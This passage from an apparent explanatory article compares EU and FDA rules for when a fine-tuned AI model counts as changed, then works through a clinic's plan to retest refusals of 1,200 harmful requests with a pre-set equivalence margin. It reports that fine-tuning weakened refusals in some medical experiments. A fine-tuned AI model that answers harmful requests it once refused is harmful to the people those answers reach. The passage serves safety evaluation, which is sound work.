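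The threshold applies only to other companies' changes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that fine-tuning by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. An updated model can therefore legally remain the same model even if its behaviour has changed considerably.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, has a test for models with systemic risk that is closer to an equivalence test. It allows a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks for the risk in question, and the developer must know of no difference that would increase the risk. A quick benchmark may have too small a sample to detect anything but large changes.

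In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI software get approval for later changes in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Vecchione, writing about the previous version in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reported that such a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker needs no new application for each change the plan covers, but other modifications can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

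Of these rules, the FDA's approach best fits the evidence on fine-tuning, because it can require the maker to test each new version by methods agreed beforehand. The approach works only if those tests also cover behaviour the change was not meant to affect. A plan that tested only the quality of summaries would have missed the loss of refusals in several medical fine-tuning experiments.

### A retest at the clinic

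The clinic can write a similar plan even if no regulator requires one. Before training, the staff record the prompt template, system message, reasoning level and precision they will use. They choose 1,200 harmful requests, some worded as their users would write them, and decide that the failure rate may rise by at most one percentage point. They run the original model on the requests twice to see how much its results vary.

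Suppose the original and fine-tuned versions both give a harmful answer to the same 8 requests, only the fine-tuned version does so on another 20, and only the original on another 4. The failure rate has risen from 1.0% to 2.3%, and the 90% interval for the rise runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 points. The upper end is above the one-point margin, so the guarantee does not carry over. The whole interval is also above zero, which is good evidence that refusals have become less reliable. If staff had chosen the margin after seeing the interval, they could have picked 2.5 points and declared the two versions equivalent.

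The staff also test whether the model follows the system message and calls other programs correctly. If 300 independent, typical calls contain no errors, the error rate for such calls is probably below 1%. If constrained decoding enforces the format, the staff record only unfinished answers and how much probability the mask removes.

If developers retrain the model with safety examples mixed in, the result is another version, and they must repeat the tests on it. They should use fresh requests for the final check, because a version chosen for doing well on one set of requests will tend to do worse on another.
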